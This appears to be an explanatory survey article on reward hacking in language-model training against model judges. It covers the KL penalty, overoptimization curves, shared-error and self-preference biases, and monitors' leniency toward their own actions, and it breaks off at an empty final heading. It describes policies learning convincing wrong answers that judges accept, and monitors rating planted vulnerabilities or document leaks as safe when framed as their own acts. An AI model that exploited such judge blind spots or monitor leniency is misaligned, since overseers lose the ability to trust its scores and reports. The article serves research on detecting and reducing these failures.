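# How a policy learns to exploit the blind spots of its own judge

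## How a model is trained against a judge

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then train it to solve mathematics problems correctly, write working code, and converse clearly and harmlessly. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A program can score a sum or a coding exercise by comparing the result with an answer key or by running tests. No such program exists for an essay or a piece of advice, and human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to score these answers.

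The *policy* is the model being trained. The *judge* is the model whose scores or verdicts serve as the reward, and a *candidate* is an answer to be scored. Some judges are reward models, which are networks that output a single number for an answer. Others are ordinary language models prompted to give a grade. Both kinds make mistakes, and some of the mistakes follow a pattern. For example, a judge may overrate long answers or false proofs with a confident last line. A class of answers that the judge overrates is called a *blind spot*. The training algorithm uses only the scores, so a policy can earn the same reward by producing answers in a blind spot as by getting better at the task. *Reward hacking* occurs when the judge's score rises without an improvement in true quality. Detecting it requires a *hidden check*, such as an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge has access to.

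In many current systems, the judge is closely related to the policy, and in some it is the same network. Researchers disagree about whether this makes reward hacking worse.

### From a score to a changed model

A training step starts with a prompt. The policy writes several answers, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. The judge scores each answer. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that the words of the high-scoring answers become a little more probable and the words of the low-scoring ones a little less. Training repeats this step many times.

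Two algorithms recur in the experiments, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO, the older standard method, needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops that network and compares answers with each other. It samples a group of answers to one question (64 in the DeepSeekMath run), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. An answer therefore counts as good or bad only relative to the others in its group. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any word's probability very far in one update.

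*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method (DPO) that needs no sampling during training. DPO starts from a fixed set of pairs, each containing a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. When a model acts as the judge, it labels all the pairs before training begins, and its errors enter through those labels.

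A judge's errors can also do harm without any training. In *best-of-n selection*, the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. A larger n creates more chances for the system to select an answer that the judge overrates.

### The KL penalty

Most versions of this training include a term that holds the policy near its starting point. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

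where r(x,y) is the judge's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy and π_ref is a reference model, usually the policy as it was before training. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the answers the policy now gives, ask how many times likelier each has become since the start, and average the logarithms. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. A policy that always gives an answer it used to give once in a hundred tries has a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6. The coefficient β is the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the policy stays among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it does not collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

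The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. DPO inverts this formula to get an implied reward from the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's. It then trains the policy directly by fitting that reward to the preference pairs.

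### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose a policy answers 30% of a set of hard questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of those answers. Another 69% of its answers are wrong in ordinary ways, and the judge accepts 10% of them. The last 1% are wrong but convincing, and the judge accepts all of them. The reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so the average reward for each kind of answer is its acceptance rate.

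At β = 0.1, the correct answers get a weight of 0.30 × exp(9), or about 2,431. The ordinary wrong answers get 0.69 × exp(1), or about 1.9, and the convincing wrong answers get 0.01 × exp(10), or about 220. Correct answers therefore make up about 92% of the total weight. The same calculation for other values of β gives the following.

| β | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Convincing wrong | Judge's pass rate |
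|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 30% | 69% | 1% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 31% | 3% | 66% |
| 0.14 | 93% | 1% | 6% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 92% | under 0.1% | 8% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 92% |
| 0.02 | 17% | 0% | 83% | 98% |

Training does what its designers want until β falls to about 0.14. The judge accepts correct answers 80 points more often than ordinary errors, so the policy quickly stops producing ordinary errors. After that, it can gain acceptance only by replacing correct answers with convincing errors, which the judge accepts 10 points more often. The ratio of convincing errors to correct answers is 1/30 × exp(0.1/β), so convincing errors outnumber correct answers once β falls below roughly 0.03.

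The score does not show when accuracy starts to fall. Between β = 0.14 and β = 0.02, the pass rate rises gradually from 90% to 98% while accuracy falls from 93% to 17%. The *judge–truth gap*, the pass rate minus accuracy as measured by a hidden check, goes from slightly below zero to about 81 points. Testing the judge before training would not have helped much either. The judge is right on 89% of the untrained policy's answers, and a sample of a hundred of them contains about one of the dangerous kind. The same judge is right on about 15% of the β = 0.02 policy's answers.

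Best-of-n selection has the same problem. If the judge gives the three kinds of answer fixed scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 1, the chance that the winning answer is correct is 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ. This peaks at 88% with ten samples and falls to 37% with a hundred.

The example is idealized. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, and it can only reinforce a convincing error that the policy produces. If the policy makes such an error in 1% of its answers, a group of 64 answers contains at least one about half the time. The values of β also do not carry over to GRPO runs, because GRPO rescales the rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04 with these rescaled rewards.

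### The measured rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurement of this curve, made at OpenAI. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Such a stand-in for the truth is called a *gold judge*, and it can itself be wrong. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimized policies against the smaller judges, using PPO or best-of-n selection, and scored the results separately with the gold judge.

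The gold score rose and then fell, while the small judges' scores kept rising. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) after best-of-n selection and d(a − b·log d) after reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller b, so the gold score declined more gently. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

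Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true quality to answers outside the range the judge was trained on, where features that used to go with quality no longer do. In their example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better at some length beyond it. Independent, well-behaved noise in the judge's score cannot explain the decline, because pushing up a score with only that kind of error would still raise true quality, though more slowly than the score suggests.

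The policy, judge and gold judge all came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, which is a weakness in the design for studying kinship between models. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might keep their synthetic results from transferring to real settings. If the judge and the gold judge shared a flaw, exploiting it would not lower the gold judge's score.

DPO follows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality, and found a good fit.

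Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the experiment with newer models and a gold judge from another family. A Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels. The judges were Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and a Qwen3 model wrote 8,192 answers per test prompt. They applied best-of-n selection and also reweighted the answers by the exponential formula used in the three-answer example. The best gold score reachable with a judge grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons the judge had learned from. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they covered, multiplies that quantity by only about 1.4. Their theory also implies that the useful amount of divergence grows with log M, and that going further risks over-optimizing. They did not train a policy,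 so the result concerns selection among answers that the starting model already writes.

The KL penalty is popular, but it is unclear how much it helps. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. Some recent recipes leave it out. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does so to encourage exploration in a stage where the reward comes from checking the final answer, so there is no model judge to drift away from.

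Others keep the penalty but reset the reference model to the current policy during training. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its models Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 this way. In the three-answer example, each reset applies the exponential factor again, so five rounds at β = 0.1 against an unchanged judge give the same result as one round at β = 0.02, with 83% convincing errors. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* also resets the reference model, but it retrains the reward model on the policy's new answers each time, so the judge can adapt as the policy changes.

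### How closely judge and policy are related

*Shared origin* covers any overlap between the two models, and it comes in degrees:

- The same weights. One network writes the answers and, under another prompt, grades them, or the judge is a recent copy of the policy.
- The same base model. Two networks start from identical pretrained weights and part ways in later training. *DeepSeekMath* is a case: its first reward model grew out of the base model from which the policy also descends.
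- The same family. The models differ in size but come from one developer, with similar designs and data, like the GPT-3 models of Gao and colleagues or the Qwen3 models of Aouad and colleagues.
- Similar training data. The developers differ, but their models have read much of the same web text and sometimes each other's output. This overlap is the hardest to measure, since few developers publish their data.

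Laboratories have used closely related judges for years. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. The assistant wrote two answers to a provocative prompt, and a feedback model, typically one of Anthropic's pretrained models, picked the less harmful one using one of 16 written principles. Anthropic trained a preference model on 182,831 of these verdicts and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and used its score as the reward. The model that wrote the pairs was also the policy's starting point. Bai and colleagues suspected that this helped, because the preference model would then have been trained on the kind of answer the policy produces, at least early on.

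The researchers also encountered reward hacking. Over-trained models became too harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, or added stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. Rewording the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, as did making the labels less certain. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, and training went better after the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%.

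In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model replaces human raters, the policy is optimized for that one model's approximation of human values, and the reward inherits the model's blind spots.

Some later systems use the model as its own judge. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that combines checkable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model also learns from evaluating its own outputs against written criteria. The purpose is to train on tasks that have no answer key. Kimi's announcement of the model gives writing a research report as an example.

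For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the separate reward model that outputs a number. It uses a generative reward model (GRM), which writes out an evaluation and grades answers by rubric. The policy is its own judge ("the actor network natively functions as the GRM"), and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek says that the model uses its reasoning ability when it evaluates answers and that this makes the scoring highly robust, but the passage reports no test of that robustness against a hidden check. DeepSeek still uses rules or test cases where they can verify an answer.

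The judge may also be a slightly older copy of the policy. In Fan, Ren and colleagues' *AudioRSI* (2026), a system for answering questions about sound recordings, a copy of the policy compares eight answers pair by pair within GRPO, and each answer's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 200 steps the current policy replaces the judge, unless its accuracy has fallen. *AudioRSI*, which reports accuracy gains, gives equal weight in the reward to this score and to an answer key. A wrong answer that wins all seven of its comparisons therefore gets no more reward than a correct answer that loses all seven.

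## The view that shared origins mean shared errors

Some of a policy's errors are random slips that vary from one sample to the next. Others come from what the network has learned, such as a false belief about a drug or a faulty method for a type of integral. The policy repeats these errors because the same internal representations keep producing them. A judge with the same representations evaluates the answer using the same false belief or faulty method, so it rates the error as plausible. On this view, the judge wrongly accepts the errors that the policy makes most often, which gives training many chances to reinforce them.

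The overlap between a policy's errors and its judge's blind spots can matter more than the judge's overall quality. Suppose a policy makes a common error in 20% of its answers and a rare error in 2%. A related judge wrongly accepts the common error 50% of the time and the rare one 5% of the time. For an unrelated judge, these rates are swapped. On a test set with equal numbers of both errors, the two judges have the same *false-positive rate*, since each accepts 27.5% of the wrong answers. But they differ in *exposure*, which is how often the starting policy produces an error multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Total exposure across both errors is 10.1% with the related judge and 2% with the unrelated one.

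People who make this argument often treat three claims as one. The first is that related models make correlated errors, getting the same questions wrong in the same way. The second is that judges tend toward self-preference, scoring their own outputs higher than the quality warrants, perhaps because they favor a familiar style. The third is that models are lenient toward their own acts, rating an action more favorably when the conversation presents it as something they have just done. Correlated errors call for a judge with different knowledge, while rewriting the text might be enough to counter a preference for style. Leniency might disappear if the same model graded the action in a new conversation.

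### Correlated errors

Raw agreement is a poor measure of how alike two models are. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. For two models that are each right half the time, the figure is 50%. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this by computing (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp), where c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. But error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which is a serious flaw for studying judges because a judge that would have given a different wrong answer has some basis for rejecting the candidate answer.

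Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept the formula and redefined both of its terms. Their measure, CAPA, applies to multiple-choice questions. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities:

$$c_{\mathrm{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{i}p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i)$$

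Here D is the set of questions, and p₁(o_i) and p₂(o_i) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o_i. The agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\mathrm{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+u\,(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)$$

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and u is the average, over all the questions, of 1/(number of options − 1), which is 1/3 if every question has four options. The first term covers the case where both models are right. The second covers the case where both are wrong and happen to land on the same wrong option, assuming that each spreads its errors evenly. CAPA is then

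$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models give definite answers to 100 questions with four options each, and each model gets 70 right. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. Both models are right on the same 60 questions and both are wrong on 20. If they give the same wrong answer on 16 of those 20, observed agreement is 0.76 and CAPA is 0.50. If they give the same wrong answer on only two, observed agreement is 0.62 and CAPA is 0.21. Error consistency is 0.52 in both cases.

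CAPA does not count random errors. If two identical copies of a model put 70% on the right option and 10% on each wrong one for every question, their CAPA is zero, because their errors are all sampling noise and one copy's mistakes don't predict the other's.

Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard problems in 14 fields, to test whether judges favor models similar to themselves. They asked each question twice, once with options and once without, and used the multiple-choice answers to measure the similarity between models. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The share of a model's answers that a judge accepted rose with the model's similarity to that judge, with an average correlation of 0.84.

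Part of this correlation reflects skill, because an accurate model deserves a high score and also tends to resemble an accurate judge. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained statistically significant for all nine. It was lowest for Llama-3.3-70B and highest for Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models, which tied. The distortion can be large. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although their accuracies on the multiple-choice versions were 41% and 51%. The judge–truth gap was therefore about 30 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 16 for Llama-3.1-70B.

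These averages for whole models are consistent with the idea that a judge accepts the errors it would make itself, but they don't show whether this happens on individual answers. Where it does, having the judge write its own answer before using the candidate answer (commit-first judging) would help little, because the judge would tend to write the same wrong answer.

Choosing a judge from another developer reduces shared errors only if the developers' models make different errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after correcting for chance. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. These models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker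 than today's, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

### Preference for one's own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) focused on self-preference. Models could often pick out their own summaries of news articles, and they scored those summaries higher than others that human annotators considered equally good. This preference increased roughly linearly with a model's ability to recognize its own text.

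A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To check for this, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with answer keys, such as mathematics and coding. Stronger models favored their own answers more, and much of that preference was justified. The harmful cases, in which a judge chose its own wrong answer over a right one, occurred mainly on questions the judge itself answered poorly, as the argument from shared errors would predict.

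A judge may vote for its own inferior answer because it prefers its own work, but a judge that finds the question too hard would also be expected to make this mistake, whoever wrote the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by taking cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, replacing it with another model's answer that was also worse, and comparing how readily the judge voted for each. Across four earlier experiments, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the measured self-preference remained when the bad answer came from another model, and only about half of the individual results stayed statistically significant. On the news summaries, the effect reversed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 18 to 23 points more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for their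 own.

Some self-preference remained. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of beating a right one, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. This gap was measured on only 50 questions, but other large models showed a similar one.

This is strong evidence against the idea that judges favor answers because they wrote them, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they share the policy's errors. When one network is both policy and judge, the judge is weak on every question that the policy systematically gets wrong. An unrelated judge of equal ability is weak on a partly different set of questions. Roytburg and colleagues' control cannot detect that difference, because it holds the judge and the question fixed and changes only which model wrote the answer. The remaining 10% therefore estimates the effect of authorship,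 not the full effect of a shared origin.

#### How much a family resemblance is worth

Two other methods also find a preference that quality does not explain, though a small one. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people rate 5,364 answers from nine models, had the same nine models judge them, and fitted a regression. In simplified form it is

$$\text{judge's score}=a_j+\beta_j\cdot\text{human score}+\gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}]+\lambda\,[\text{same family}]$$

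where each bracket equals 1 if its label applies and 0 otherwise. The constants a_j and β_j allow for judges that are lenient overall or that track human ratings loosely, so γ_j and λ capture only the extra credit for the judge itself and for its relatives. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves extra credit, and the GPT and Claude judges also favored their families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down. The typical self-preference was around 0.02 on a scale where most scores lay between 0.9 and 1.

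In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured family preference without letting any judge grade its own text. Judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) made 9,312 pairwise judgments. The researchers held the candidate's family fixed and changed the judge, because comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly measures which family writes better. That comparison made Qwen look very biased and Yi not at all. With the candidate's family fixed, Yi's answers, for example, won 49.7% of the support from the Yi judge and 42.1% on average from the other three. All four families got more support from their own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. More than half of the pairs got a different winner when the two answers swapped places, so the order of presentation was a much larger source of error than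 family preference.

#### Familiar wording and shared belief

A model may favor its own answers because their wording is familiar, even if it does not recognize them as its own. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for it. According to *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), nearly all the judges tested favored answers with lower perplexity, which suggests that they reward familiar text whoever wrote it. Awuni and colleagues found that, on average, a judge gave each word or word fragment about twice as much probability in answers from its own model family as in answers from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced judges' preference for their own family by 61%, but a significant part remained.

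Familiarity does not fully explain why judges favor their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were all in the quarter most predictable to the judge. Judges still favored their own, clearly on coding problems and barely on health questions. The preference was stronger for answers that a judge identified as its own.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to remove the cues that let a judge identify its own answer. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and gave reasons for their answers. They then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. When a judge's own answer was the wrong one, its tendency to vote for that answer correlated with its tendency to identify the answer as its own (a correlation of 0.63). Replacing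 two words of the judge's answer with synonyms reduced both tendencies.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. Without differences in style, the judge favored the answer it agreed with. They call this *shared belief*, and it turns self-preference into correlated error when the judge accepts a wrong answer because it holds the same wrong view. Rewording the answers cannot remove this effect, since a judge has to rely on its beliefs about what is correct.

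Style still mattered in a further test that attached each model's reasoning to the other's choice. The three stronger models moved toward the competitor's correct choice when it came with reasoning they had written themselves. A check by Roytburg and colleagues also suggests that agreement with the content explains only part of the surplus. They restricted their control to other models' answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. If agreement caused the surplus, this should have removed it, but the results stayed much the same, though noisier.

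#### Whether larger judges are fairer

Findings seem to conflict on whether larger models favor their own answers less. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the win rate each judge gave its own answers with the rate given by a panel of three other models. When Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, their rate exceeded the panel's by 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and by 2.1 points at 14 billion. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models on pairs of answers with almost equal scores, and found that more capable models were often no less biased and sometimes more so.

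Very small models probably look biased toward their own answers because they are bad judges. A judge that votes at random gives its own answers a 50% win rate, which looks like a large bias if they deserve to win only a few percent of the time. Yang and colleagues excluded judges that could not reliably spot a clearly better answer. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the kind of comparison that Chen and colleagues had made, the trend reversed and the surplus rose with model size, from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 5 points at 7 billion, 9 at 14 billion and 12 at 32 billion. Larger judges make fewer errors overall, but authorship seems to play a larger part in the errors that remain.

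Chen and colleagues also found that two different models favored their own answers less after training on the same data. Such training makes the models more alike, so each judge may have come to like the other's answers as much as its own without getting better at spotting errors in either.

Removing self-preference from inside the network has also proved difficult. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added a fixed vector to a Llama model's internal activations while it judged summaries. Three of the four vectors they tried reversed 97% of the model's unjustified votes for its own summaries, but also between 47% and 93% of its justified ones.

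### Leniency toward one's own acts

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the text of an action fixed and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. They studied ten models as monitors, which rate whether an action is safe or correct before it is carried out. In the baseline, a user presents the action in a new conversation and asks for a rating. In a second layout, the action appears as the model's own previous turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In a third, the model produces both the action and the rating in a single turn.

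Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. On coding tasks, the researchers measured how well GPT-5's ratings separated working patches, which passed the software's tests, from broken ones, which failed. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one turn. Ratings of broken patches rose more than ratings of working ones. In one security test, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch containing a planted vulnerability when the patch appeared as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline and 0 when the leak appeared as its own act.

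Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. In the baseline layout, average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The bias was usually much weaker when a model rated another model's work, so the layout alone did not explain it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both self-attributing layouts. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of other models' outputs could therefore miss the bias. Giving the model more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

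This bias is the easiest of the three to avoid in training. A judge that receives each candidate as text to grade in a new conversation is in the baseline condition, even if it has the same weights as the policy. The risk is greater when a model critiques its work in the same conversation that produced it.

### From a biased judge to an exploited one

In most of these experiments, a model judges a fixed set of answers and the researchers measure its bias. Nothing in this setup searches for answers that the judge overrates, so the results do not show that a policy would learn to exploit the bias during training.

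A policy could not exploit a judge's bias in this way if the bias raised every score equally. Self-preference studies compare a judge's own answers with answers from other sources, but in the usual training setup all the candidates come from the policy. If the judge adds five points to each of them, GRPO removes the bonus when it subtracts the group's average. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective is also unchanged, because a constant added to every score disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. Overrating matters only when the judge overrates some of the policy's answers more than others. Khullar and colleagues' finding that ratings of broken patches rose most is evidence of such uneven overrating.

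A taste for familiar text is also uneven, and its effect can be calculated in an idealized case. Suppose the judge has the policy's starting weights and adds c·log π_ref(y|x) to the score of each answer. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+c/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If c equals β, training squares the starting probabilities before it applies the rest of the reward, so an answer that was twice as common as another becomes four times as common. This helps when the policy's usual answer is right and entrenches the error when it is wrong. Real judges are more complicated, and the perplexity studies measured average predictability per word, so the formula shows only the direction of the effect.

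In their one training experiment, Goel and colleagues trained student models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from weaker supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Students gained less on tasks where they were more similar to their supervisor. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. But the students learned to imitate labels that the supervisors had written in advance, so they never searched for answers that would score well. The experiment shows that a student has less to learn from a similar supervisor, but it does not show reward hacking.

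An early case of a model optimizing for its own judge's approval involved no training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used a single model to grade and revise 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the model acted as judge, giving scores and written feedback based on a rubric, and then as author, revising the essay. The researchers hired 23 annotators with humanities backgrounds to grade every version on the same rubric, without seeing the earlier drafts.

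With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which the judge's and annotators' scores both kept rising. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the annotators' scores rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge rely on the same misleading cues because they are the same model, and so drift toward a "shared adversarial example", an essay that both wrongly rate as good.

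In the experiment's controls, a shared conversation seems to have mattered more than shared weights. A second copy of GPT-3.5, which graded each essay without the conversation history, stayed close to the human scores. It had the same weights and presumably the same blind spots, but the revisions had not exploited them. The gap between the judge in the loop and the annotators also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. This fits Khullar and colleagues' results better than it fits the argument from shared errors. However, five rounds of editing is far less optimization than a training run, and because the same model always played both roles, the experiment could not show whether a different judge would have done better.

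Testing the argument directly would require training the same policy against several judges that are equally accurate but differ in how closely they are related to it, then comparing the results with a hidden check. Training against judges from other families comes close to this, but those judges usually differ in skill too. Goel and colleagues likewise say that showing that similarity causes the bias would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which is still an open problem.

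## The view that any judge shown an answer can be persuaded

A judge sometimes accepts a wrong answer to a question that it can answer correctly, so missing knowledge cannot explain the mistake. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) argues that a judge without an answer key ends up scoring how plausible the candidate looks, because on most reasoning problems it is easier to recognize a plausible answer than to verify one. In this account, the policy then learns during training to produce wrong answers that look right. On this view, a judge from another developer has much the same weakness, and the remedy is commit-first judging.

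### Wrong verdicts on solvable problems

In an early test, described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare two weaker models' answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. In 14 of the 20 comparisons, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. They also describe an elementary problem that GPT-4 solved on its own but graded wrongly after reading the two answers.

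A prompt telling GPT-4 to solve each problem before grading cut the failures to six. GPT-4 could still see the answers, and in many cases its solution repeated exactly the mistake they contained. When GPT-4 wrote its solution separately and then received it as a reference, three failures remained. Ten questions are too few for precise rates, but the copied mistakes suggest that a candidate answer can influence the judge's own solution.

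Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found the same separation between solving and judging in 11 judges. After controlling for whether the graded answer was right, the correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and correctly grading another model's answer to it was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. Judges leaned toward the verdict "correct", so they did well on correct answers and much worse on wrong ones, often even when they could answer the question themselves. The share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right, depending on the judge, so there was a judge–truth gap before any training.

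Work on what a judge sees also gives this view indirect support. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a benchmark of claims about source documents, the best judge without the document had a balanced accuracy of 0.587 (chance is 0.5), while the worst judge with the document reached 0.775. But a judge without the document lacks information it needs to check the claims. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to check the answer, so Zhou still has to explain why a judge fails in that case.

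### How large the gap can get

Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and n its false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge passes a(1 − n) of the answers correctly and (1 − a)f of them wrongly. Subtracting the accuracy from this pass rate gives the judge–truth gap:

$$\text{gap}=a(1-n)+(1-a)f-a=(1-a)f-a\,n$$

The term (1 − a)f counts wrong answers that the judge accepts. The term a·n counts correct answers that the judge rejects, and it can hide part of the problem, since the gap is zero when the judge makes both errors equally often. Because f is at most 1 and n is at least 0, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a.

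In Zhou's main experiment, the untrained policy was right 20.9% of the time. The judge accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of its right ones. The formula gives a gap between pass rate and accuracy of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 50.7 percentage points. Adding this to the 20.9% accuracy gives the observed pass rate of 71.6%. Almost all of the gap comes from accepted wrong answers. Small judges tend to err in this direction. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best judges made about 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers.

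Zhou describes 1 − a, the ceiling on the gap between pass rate and accuracy, as a falsifiable bound. If a is the current accuracy, no measurement could exceed the ceiling, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. But Zhou usually computes it from the accuracy before training, and that version can fail because it assumes that training leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. Zhou's other empirical claim is that training raises the false-positive rate enough to bring the gap near the ceiling.

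### Self-play on grade-school mathematics

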